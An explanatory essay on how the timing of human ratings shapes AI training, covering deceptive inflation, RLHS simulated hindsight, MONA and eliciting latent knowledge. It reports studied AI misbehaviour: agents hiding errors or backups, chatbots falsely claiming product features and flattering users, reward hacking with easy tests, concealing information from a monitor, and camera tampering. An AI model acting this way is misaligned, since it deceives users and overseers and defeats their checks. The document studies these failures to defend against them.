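Suppose a failed installation is worth −4 and not attempting one is worth 0. If the error is visible, the rater gives −4. If the agent hides the error, the rater sees no message about the installation and has to guess what happened. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure gives 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. The installation failed equally badly in both cases, but training on these scores will favour hiding the error. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*.

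Suspicious raters cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*. If an installation normally succeeds without printing anything, but the rater takes silence to mean that the agent skipped it, the agent can earn a better score by printing a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if ordinary RLHF settles on the wrong behaviour because raters see only part of what happened, that behaviour must involve at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

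A developer who knows what raters believe can often infer the raters' goals from their scores. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* represents a belief as a short list of features, such as whether the task is finished and whether the agent lost any data, because people don't form beliefs about every file on a computer. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 10% chance of lost data behind one log and a 40% chance behind another, and the logs are otherwise equally good. If the rater scores the first log 6 points higher, losing data must count as −6 / 0.3 = −20. But if the rater believed that every log carried the same 10% risk, the scores would not reveal how bad the rater considers a loss. The paper proves that the developer can recover the goal if the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

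A score can be ambiguous even when the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly. In the installation example, a successful run produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Suppose the rater gives that log a 5 and thinks the two cases equally likely. The cases could be worth 5 and 5, or 1 and 9, or 9 and 1. More comparisons won't show which pair is right, because the rater can never see which case they are scoring. A developer who fits the wrong pair could train the agent to switch error messages off.

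Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four simulated cases in which the raters' beliefs were known exactly. Ordinary training led to the wrong behaviour in all four, and training that accounted for the raters' beliefs led to the right behaviour in three. The fourth case failed because of this kind of ambiguity. The ambiguity was also present in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

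### When the belief model is wrong

Developers normally have to guess what raters believe. Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred goal. But the threshold for a small enough error can be very low when two logs look nearly the same to the rater.

Suppose the rater thinks the chance of lost data is 10% for one log and 13% for another. If a loss is worth −20, the first log scores 0.6 higher. A developer who assumes the rater's beliefs were 12% and 11% is off by only 2 percentage points on each, but will calculate that a loss is worth 0.6 / 0.01 = +60 and train the agent to lose data. An ordinary reward model fitted to the same scores would have favoured the first log, which the rater thought was safer.

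A correct model of the rater's beliefs doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Lang and colleagues construct a case where, even with a correct model, one of the goals that fit the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than ordinary training would.

A belief model can also lead a developer to mistake a real preference for an error. For example, people may really want a self-driving car to brake instead of swerving. A developer who attributed that preference to misjudged probabilities would "correct" it, and choices alone can't show whether the developer is right. Lang and colleagues note that learning both what a person values and how they turn those values into choices requires further assumptions.

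The belief model doesn't have to be exact. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* shows that a more flexible model can work if it can represent every goal and every pattern of scores that the true beliefs would allow. The result is theoretical so far, and a more flexible model presumably leaves more goals that fit the data.

It may be easier to collect more evidence about what raters believe. A developer can show some raters the complete record of what the agent did and others only the log, then compare their scores. Lang and colleagues mention a related proposal to combine a few expensive ratings made with full information and many cheap ones made without it. They also suggest letting raters question the AI about what they can't see, although that works only if its answers are reliable.

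Developers can also ask raters what they believe. For the two cars, they could ask "Can car A still stop?" after the rater has chosen. If a rater picks car A and answers yes, the developer knows to correct the rater's belief about the brakes. If the rater picks car A and answers no, the rater either doesn't mind the crash or is scoring only what the clip shows, and the developer should find out which before training on that choice.

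## Training on foresight ratings and on simulated hindsight

A rater who wrongly thinks that car A can brake in time will make the same mistake about any car near that wall. Other mistakes depend on the output, because some outputs raise a rater's expectations more than others. If a developer trains an AI system on the ratings, the system is rewarded for raising expectations and gets better at it, whether or not the results improve.

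Suppose shoppers need a television with 8K resolution, and the only one they can afford lacks it. Half of a chatbot's replies say so, and the shoppers who get them buy nothing and rate the chat 3 out of 5. The other half falsely say that the television has 8K, and the shoppers who get those buy it and rate the chat 5. If they had rated the chat after the television arrived, they would have given it a 1. Training on the early ratings makes the false reply more common. If the chatbot ends up giving only the false reply, the average rating rises from 4 to 5, while the share of shoppers with the wrong television rises from half to all.

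The raters' shared error, b in the earlier formula, is 0 for the true reply and +4 for the false one, so neither comparing the replies nor adding raters removes it. Training favours the highest-rated replies, so it also tends to favour those with the largest b.

### Two deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The new version flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

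OpenAI's fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives short-term feedback a smaller role. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to the chatbot's memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies, but it called this an early assessment. The clicks probably contributed, but neither explanation reports a test that removed only the clicks, so we don't know how much they contributed.

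A thumbs-up is not always a forecast. A user who clicks it after a chatbot praises their business plan may be accurately reporting that they enjoyed the praise. The rating involves a forecasting error only if they also liked the reply because it made them expect the plan to work.

OpenAI's launch test relied on similar evidence. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and the company released it although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. A reply that pleases people for a bad reason will please them in a trial as well as in the training data.

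An experiment with Meta's chatbot provides a cleaner measurement. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart emoji. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this reward alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

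| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version trained with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still typing. The hearts partly marked the end of a pleasant chat, but the reward model learned to reward the goodbye itself. Training can exploit this sort of error as easily as a bad forecast, even though the users hadn't mispredicted anything.

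### Hindsight simulation step by step

If an output can inflate the rater's forecast, one remedy is to show the rater what happened before asking for the rating. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and some would be harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They first released it in 2025 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. In the main test of RLHS, a chatbot advises customers of an online shop.

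1. **Set up the shop.** The program picks a type of product and creates three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the features. The customer doesn't, but has one feature that they must have.
2. **Generate two conversations,** as if the customer had visited two shops.
3. **Simulate the choice.** After a conversation, the customer buys one of the options or leaves.
4. **Simulate the outcome.** The customer learns, for example, whether the item has the feature they needed.
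5. **Collect the rating.** The customer says which shop served them better.
6. **Train the chatbot** on many such comparisons.

The control version leaves out step 4, so the customer compares the shops while still believing what the chatbots said. The resulting rating reflects the foresight value defined earlier, and adding step 4 makes it reflect the hindsight value.

Because of step 3, a warning that stops someone from buying the wrong television gets credit for preventing the purchase. For the same reason, the chatbot may not be penalized for a false claim that changes nobody's decision.

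### What the simulator may read

If the simulator took its facts from the conversation, a false claim about 8K would carry over into the simulated outcome and earn a high rating again. Liang and colleagues therefore keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot can still influence which product the customer buys, but not what features that product has.

The simulator's own mistakes can still do harm. If the simulator overrates the battery life of one brand of laptop, the chatbot can't enlarge that mistake, but it can earn higher ratings by steering customers towards the brand. Because the customer has read the conversation before giving the rating, a chatbot could also gain by persuading people that they never really needed 8K. The definitions in RLHS exclude this possibility by treating the customer's preferences as fixed.

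A simulator can easily end up reading the output whose consequences it predicts. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an independent method in which a language model reads a prompt and a reply, predicts possible chains of events in society, and describes how they would affect groups such as small business owners. The chatbot rewrites its reply using this feedback, and the developer can train it on the rewritten versions. The method improved results by over 20% on 100 prompts with indirect harms, such as those that arise only when someone acts on the advice. But the model might also predict better outcomes after reading a reply that confidently describes good results, so training on its predictions could reward confidence.

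For a software agent, the simulator needs the agent's planned action as input. The developer can provide the exact command and a copy of the disk, and leave out the agent's explanation of why the command is safe.

### How much hindsight is enough

Some consequences always lie beyond the end of the simulation. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far these can distort a comparison between two AI systems. If the rater sees N steps of what follows and counts only those, the error in the difference between the systems' values is at most

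γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the bound with no hindsight is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which is nearly useless because the two systems' total values can't differ by more than 10.

To apply the bound to ratings, suppose one system is better than another by a total of 1. By the earlier comparison formula, a rater who saw the whole future would prefer the better system 73% of the time.

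| Steps of outcome shown | Largest error | How often the rater may prefer the better system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | almost never to almost always |
| 20 | 1.1 | 48% to 89% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 72% to 74% |

Simulations must run much longer to capture slow consequences. With γ at 0.99, the bound is still about 60 after 50 steps. It reaches 0.05 after roughly 750 steps, or about two years if each step is a day.

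The result assumes that the outcomes shown are accurate and that the rater judges them without outcome bias. In practice, a simulator's predictions usually get worse further into the future, so simulating more steps can add prediction error while removing the error from leaving out later outcomes. The best simulation length is probably shorter than the bound suggests.

The theorem also doesn't model the errors that RLHS is meant to fix. It assumes that a rater without hindsight ignores the future, but real raters imagine the future and may believe a chatbot's false description of it. If they imagine the best possible future for one system and the worst for the other, and the truth is the reverse, their error can be twice the theorem's bound. The support for RLHS therefore comes more from its experiments than from this proof.

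### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues measured *true utility* separately from the ratings. A customer who leaves without buying gets 0, and one who buys an unsuitable item gets −1. A customer who buys a suitable item gets the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid. Paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 gives 0.77.

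They trained the chatbots with two common algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) fits a reward model, then has the chatbot write new replies and rewards the ones that score well. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on the recorded comparisons without a reward model. The results below are for Llama-2-7b, a small language model. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
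|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Simulated hindsight, weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, satisfaction was almost perfect, but an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable and would have been better off buying nothing. Simulated hindsight made the chatbot useful, though an average utility of 0.18 is only a modest improvement on buying nothing.

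Immediate feedback did significantly more damage with PPO than with DPO. Perhaps this is because PPO lets the chatbot try new replies during training, including false claims that weren't in the original data.

The weaker simulator was the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, a tenth the size of the stronger one, and it still produced most of the benefit. This is encouraging for developers who have no better model to use. But its task was mostly to determine whether a product had a listed feature, which is much easier than predicting how a deleted folder will harm someone next month.

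The chatbots trained on immediate feedback got their high ratings largely by claiming that products had features they lacked. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, tested this with a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8b, by recording how often it said that the cheapest option had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Claimed it before training | Claimed it after training |
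|---|---|---|
| The option has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The option lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Suppose a customer thinks there is an even chance that the option has the feature, and the chatbot knows whether it does. The chatbot's claim that it does should raise that probability to 88% before training, but only to 59% after training. Customers who keep trusting the chatbot as much as before will be wrong much more often.

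When the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products after training, the probabilities it gave to the answers suggested that it still represented which claims were true, though it had mostly stopped reporting the true ones. Teaching such a chatbot more about the products may therefore do little good while the reward stays the same.

Simulated hindsight can also miss harms. In one of RLHS's sample conversations, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options have them, but option A costs $950 and option B costs $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight says that only option A qualifies, and the customer buys it. If the simulation reveals only that the racks adjust, the customer will be satisfied and never learn that option B would have saved $180. A customer who leaves because a chatbot wrongly said that nothing was suitable has no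 purchase to regret. In these cases, the simulator also needs to show what would have happened if the customer had chosen differently.

### Testing the chatbots on people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b that they had trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on simulated hindsight. Each of the 200 participants shopped with one version. They chose from a short list of questions, read replies generated in advance and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and rated it again after buyers had learned whether the item met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

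| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about the same before they knew the outcome. A company that compared them using ratings from the end of each chat would have found no reason to prefer either.

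With the chatbot trained on hindsight, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher true utility. The relation was not significant with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. So the accuracy of an immediate rating depends on the system as well as on the rater. A developer might find before training that immediate ratings predict good outcomes, then destroy that relationship by training on them.

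The differences after the outcome are large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study used only ten shopping scenarios, so the result may not hold as widely as a sample of 200 suggests. Nobody spent their own money, and the researchers told people exactly which feature to care about. In real life, a buyer may take months to find out that a television is disappointing, and may not connect this with the chatbot's advice.

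### Labels from a language model

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied all the ratings used for training. It played the customer, predicted the outcomes in the main experiments, and chose between the two shops. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task this way. The experiments therefore test whether hindsight improves the incentive when a model gives the ratings, but they don't show how well people would rate thousands of simulated outcomes.

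To check the substitute, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. The researchers don't mention showing these people any outcomes, so the check may not apply to the ratings that RLHS relies on most.

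Some evidence suggests the effect isn't specific to shopping. Simulated hindsight also improved utility in tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight only on shopping scored 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

All of these tasks involve a short decision and an outcome that a program can look up. The models were small and are now old. A stronger chatbot might mislead customers in ways that a simulator wouldn't reveal, and a stronger simulator might predict more of the consequences. The main RLHS results and the follow-up on false claims also come from one group of researchers. A test by another group, using a current model and hindsight ratings from people, would be more informative than a test with another kind of shop.

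Researchers have also used hindsight to train software agents without human raters. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that scores a recorded action twice, once as usual and once with the environment's response added to the prompt. After an agent takes an apple from a cabinet, for example, the second prompt includes the message that it now has the apple. *RELACE* (2026) does something similar with the final outcome of the task, including tasks that failed. In both methods the action stays the same, so any change in its score comes from the added information. Because the outcomes are real, the agent can't gain by misleading a simulator. But they cover only what happened during the task, and a person might still regret the result later.

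### Waiting for real outcomes

A developer can also wait and ask users again. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation with a chatbot soon after it ended, and again when they opened an email on a similar subject, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks. They had 182 relevant conversations and gave both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart.

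| | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |

One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy on the chatbot's word, then learned that it was no longer in force. Immediate ratings miss this kind of error. But only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities. Most of the conversations were about homework, and the researchers can't rule out that hindsight bias lowered some of the later ratings. They also didn't train a chatbot on the results, so the study shows only that developers can collect such ratings.

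Users can correct their ratings only for harms they discover. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. For example, some had sent a message that Claude wrote and later felt it wasn't really theirs. But where users had adopted a false belief, the share was still above average. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory next month will probably still approve of the chatbot that confirmed it, so asking them to rate it again won't help unless they have learned the facts.

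These patterns don't prove that users preferred the harmful replies, because nobody saw how they would have rated a different one. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite harmful ones. Picking from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was harmful, so the reward model neither shared the bias of the raw clicks nor corrected for it.

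Data on users' behaviour is easier to collect than second ratings. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of training a video recommender. Training on what users did after seeing a recommendation raised watch time by 0.61%, while training on a reward model's predictions raised it by 0.54%. Training on real behaviour avoids the reward model's mistakes, but watch time doesn't show whether people were glad they watched.

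Measuring whether people keep using a chatbot has the same drawback, since someone who depends on it too much will also come back. Retention is also hard to trace to particular replies. If someone reads 200 replies in two weeks and then leaves, the departure is weak evidence about any one of them. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, but they warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model.

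A developer who decides to train on outcomes will usually have many immediate ratings and few later ones, but can use the later ones to correct the rest. Suppose replies that recommend a purchase average 4.6 when users first rate them and 3.4 a month later, while other replies average 4.0 both times. The developer could subtract 1.2 from the reward for recommending a purchase. The follow-up again needs a random sample of users, including any who have stopped using the assistant.

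The correction goes out of date as training changes the chatbot. If a developer releases a new version every week and asks users again after a month, the correction is based on a chatbot about four versions old. Simulated outcomes are available immediately, so the developer could train on those and use real outcomes, as they arrive, to find the simulator's errors.

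## Reasons to keep ratings in foresight

Training on outcomes rewards any strategy that makes outcomes look good, including ones that no rater would have approved in advance. In the earlier example of the old backup, deletion averages −1.1 once users know what they lost. Suppose an agent first removes the backup from the list that users see, then deletes it. If nine in ten of the users who lose something important never learn that a copy existed, they report only the freed disk space, worth +1. The average report is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−20) = 0.79. The harm is the same, but training on these reports would teach the agent to hide backups before deleting them.

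Someone who rates each step in advance rewards it only if they can see why it helps. They would see no reason to remove the backup from the list, so hiding the deletion would not improve the agent's rating. They might still misjudge the deletion itself.

### How MONA works

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this argument into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest average value of

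r(s₁, a₁) + γr(s₂, a₂) + γ²r(s₃, a₃) + …

Here r(s₁, a₁) is the reward for taking action a₁ in situation s₁, the other terms are the rewards for everything the agent does afterwards, and γ is the discount factor. An early action can therefore earn credit from a much later reward. MONA drops the later terms and trains the agent to maximise

rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + rᴬ(s₁, a₁).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is a reviewer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what follows.

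In the backup example, ordinary training gives hiding and then deleting the backup a total reward of 0.79, compared with 0 for leaving it alone. Under MONA, hiding the backup brings no immediate reward, and the reviewer probably considers it slightly unhelpful. A reviewer with accurate forecasts then gives the deletion −1.1, so the agent learns to avoid both steps.

TAMER robots depend on their trainer's foresight in the same way. That looked like a weakness, but MONA uses it as a safeguard.

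Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent will act optimally if the approval equals the true value of the resulting situation, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. If the approval equals the value when an expert takes over, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. But it will rarely learn a good strategy that reviewers can't recognise. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned the move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant.

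The agent can still gain by misleading the reviewer about the current step. The chatbot's false claim about the 8K television earns approval in a single message, so MONA wouldn't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA wouldn't prevent flattery either, for the same reason, and recommend combining it with other methods for such cases.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. Both methods used the same feedback but differed in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

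In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Across ten runs, ordinary training produced very easy tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Agents trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on separate tests the researchers had kept back.

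In the second task, the same model summarised a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always matched the rewarded answer, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Agents trained with MONA scored about 0.4, while those with ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost none. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' scores didn't.

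Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. The loan task is poor evidence for this, however, because the agent still concealed nationality in a run where they had accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentioning it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. The experiment supports the short horizon but gives little evidence of what the monitor or the approval added.

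The third task tested approval more directly. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could interfere with the camera and score twice. The researchers calculated perfect approval from a strategy that did the task properly. The agent trained with MONA also did the task properly, but agents that counted rewards far enough ahead tampered with the camera.

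When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent often failed to finish. They could fix this without causing tampering by letting the agent count rewards a few steps further ahead. But random errors correspond to e in the earlier formula, so the experiment didn't test b, the error that raters share.

### When approval depends on the outcome

Letting the reviewer see what an action leads to before approving it can teach the agent to influence that result. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which they didn't train, and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The agent learned to make its summaries sound more positive or negative depending on nationality, which swayed the other copy's decisions.

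They present this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the simulated hindsight that Liang and colleagues used for their shopping chatbot. In both set-ups, the agent's text influences a simulated decision and the result sets the reward, but the rewards differ. Whether a television has 8K is close to what the shopper cares about, so rewarding that outcome helped. The loan reward favoured discrimination, so an agent that could pursue it through another model's decisions did more harm. Before training on outcomes, a developer should therefore ask what a system would do if it optimised only the outcome measure.

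Farquhar and colleagues also rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, reviewers imagine finishing the task themselves and approve steps that would help them do it. This rules out any plan they couldn't carry out, so the researchers expect that it will often work better for reviewers to predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues. A prediction market could assess harder plans, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality would predict a high reward. Simulated outcomes rank lower, and real outcomes come last because calculating approval from them turns MONA back into ordinary training. The experiments cover only part of this ranking, so it rests mostly on argument.

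The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because it can reduce performance and those systems could do only limited damage. Agents have since become much more capable, so that advice needs to be reconsidered.

### Approval learned from data

No developer has perfect approval. Heath (2026) went back to the camera task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples.

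| Training | Tampered with the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data DeepMind released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. For the third row, Heath fitted two simple models to sampled runs. One predicted the chance that an action belonged to a run that went as intended, and the other predicted the chance that it belonged to a run with tampering. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

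With this approval the agent never tampered, but it seldom did the task either. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had a single run. An agent that has learned very little can't tamper with a camera, so the lack of tampering is weak evidence of safety. Heath acknowledges this and notes that longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the tampering back.

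One of the learned approval's models had learned from examples of tampering. A real developer might lack such examples, and would lack them for any trick that nobody had noticed. The learned approval's mistakes also came from simple models with 512 training examples, not from people who were too optimistic about a long plan or never thought of a harm.

Those human errors could be harmful under MONA. The rater who puts the chance of losing something important at 2% approves the deletion, so the agent learns to delete. Nothing in the training corrects that estimate, however many users then lose files, though honest reports from those users would have corrected it.

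### Predicting from outcomes, judging before acting

A developer can use outcomes to improve the forecast without rewarding the agent for those outcomes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this approach, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to follow, but they can watch the diamond on camera.

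1. Train a predictor on what really happened. Given the camera's view and a planned sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show next.
2. Predict the result of many possible plans before carrying any of them out.
3. Show people the predicted videos and ask how good each one looks. A second model can learn to imitate their judgments.
4. Carry out a plan whose predicted result people like.

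The hybrid takes the probabilities in the ideal score's sum from the predictor and the values from people. In the backup example, records of what users had to restore could correct the rater who guessed 2%, but not one who gets the chance right, underestimates how bad the loss would be, and so still allows the deletion. The impact bias, projection and ignorance of the user's tastes all remain.

The hybrid is technically a form of simulated hindsight, because the rater sees generated consequences. But the rater judges the predicted future from outside, with the values they hold before any of it happens, whereas raters in the shopping experiments had already talked to the chatbot and made a choice.

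Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why this matters with the example of a ten-second advert designed by someone who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, a viewer has decided that paperclips are wonderful and spends all their time making them. The viewer now says that things turned out very well, but would have said no if asked beforehand whether they wanted that future. Training on the later answer would reward changing the viewer's mind.

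The viewer may not notice anything wrong with the advert, even when judging it in advance. So Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest comparing many futures that look equally good to the viewer beforehand, such as those that follow different adverts. If the viewer ends up loving paperclips in only one future, that love is suspect, even if nobody knows how the advert worked. A milder version of this problem occurs when Claude users give favourable ratings to conversations that left them with false beliefs.

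People also change their minds for good reasons, and a rater who always trusts their present values would block those changes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu sketch a way to hand over judgment gradually. People would judge only the next day or so and choose which version of tomorrow's self to trust to judge the day after. This would be far too elaborate for most rating work. A user could instead say in advance which changes they want, such as learning to enjoy exercise, and the developer could count later approval only for those.

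Another weakness of the hybrid is that the camera may not show what really happened. If a plan replaces the diamond with a fake, an accurate predictor will produce a video that seems to show the diamond, and people will approve the plan. To predict that video, the predictor may need to represent the theft somewhere in its internal calculations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call this kind of information "latent knowledge" and ask how to extract it reliably. They describe several ways to train a model to report it and how each could fail. For example, the model might learn to report what a person watching the video would believe.

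### The hybrid with real raters

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* first tested a similar method in 2019, with simulated users and simple two-dimensional tasks. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried it with people. An agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying to stay on it, and the researchers trained a predictor on the recordings. They used it to generate short videos of things an agent might do. Contractors spent another 10 hours rating the videos, drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad each moment was. The second batch of videos showed behaviour that the reward model scored especially high or low, so that people could correct the model's worst mistakes.

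Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them were slips by contractors who were exploring. Even in its best case, the ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. However, it collected all three apples, while the new agent averaged two.

The instructions in this experiment told raters to score by distance to the nearest apple and to mark down moments near the edge, so they hardly had to decide what mattered. The results therefore show that people can usefully rate predicted events, but not how well they judge the value of those events. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that people must be able to recognise danger, ideally before it is too late. If a robot is holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, for example, people may not see the danger until it lets go.

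### Choosing when to ask

A developer can choose between the timings by asking four questions about the action. Each experiment compares at most two or three timings, so the choice depends mostly on argument. In the table, "simulated hindsight" means a rating from the viewpoint of someone who has lived through the simulated outcome.

| Situation | Foresight | Hybrid | Simulated hindsight | Hindsight |
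|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive too late for training | Usable | Usable if similar past cases have known outcomes | Usable if a model can predict them | Not usable |
| The agent can fake outcomes | Safest, if the rater understands the step | Risky if the predictor learned from faked records | Risky unless the facts come from a source the agent can't influence | Unsafe |
| Raters can't understand the step | Unreliable | Usable if they understand the predicted result | Usable if they understand the simulated result | Usable if they can check the real result |
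| Harm is irreversible | Usable before acting | Usable before acting | Usable before acting | Too late to prevent it |

Reversibility should be the first consideration. If the harm is irreversible, someone has to judge the action before the agent takes it, because no later rating can undo the loss. Raters can use foresight alone when they understand the action and have reliable figures for the risk. Otherwise they need the hybrid, with a predictor trained on real cases, including past accidents.

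If the harm is reversible, the developer should next ask whether the agent could disguise the outcome or change the rater's mind about it. If so, the developer shouldn't reward the agent for later ratings, however quickly they arrive. Foresight is better for steps that raters understand. For other steps, the hybrid may work if raters understand the predicted result and the predictor's records are trustworthy. If raters can't judge the step or the predicted result, the developer should split the task into smaller steps or keep the agent from doing it. Farquhar and colleagues similarly advise making each step no larger than reviewers can judge accurately.

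When the harm is reversible and the outcome is hard to fake, the outcome is better evidence than a forecast. In these cases, a developer should use real outcomes if they arrive in time and simulated ones otherwise.

Simulated hindsight suits the television case because the chatbot's claim can be checked against the product data, even though the shopper can't check it, and the shop will take the set back. If an agent permanently deletes a backup, the developer should use the hybrid and estimate the risk from restore records. If an agent reformats code that the user can restore, and the agent can't edit the tests, the developer can wait for the test results. A companion chatbot is harder because months of conversation may change what the user wants from it, which makes later satisfaction a poor reward. The developer should show people predictions based on earlier users and ask them beforehand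 which of the likely changes they would welcome.

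## Testing a rating process for these errors

A developer can find out which of the common errors their own raters make by auditing a few hundred actions, comparing what the raters expected each action to do with what it did. The raters may be too pessimistic about routine work, as students were about other people's deadlines, or the agent's explanations may have made them too optimistic.

1. Pick actions at random from everything the agent proposed, and write down what will count as harm.
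2. Show each rater the log up to the action. Ask for the probability of harm, how bad the harm would be, an overall score, and whether they would allow the action.
3. Carry out the actions in a safe copy of the environment, including those that raters refused.
4. Have a program, or a person who hasn't seen the ratings, measure what happened.
5. Show the outcome to the same raters and ask them to score the decision again, given what the agent knew at the time.
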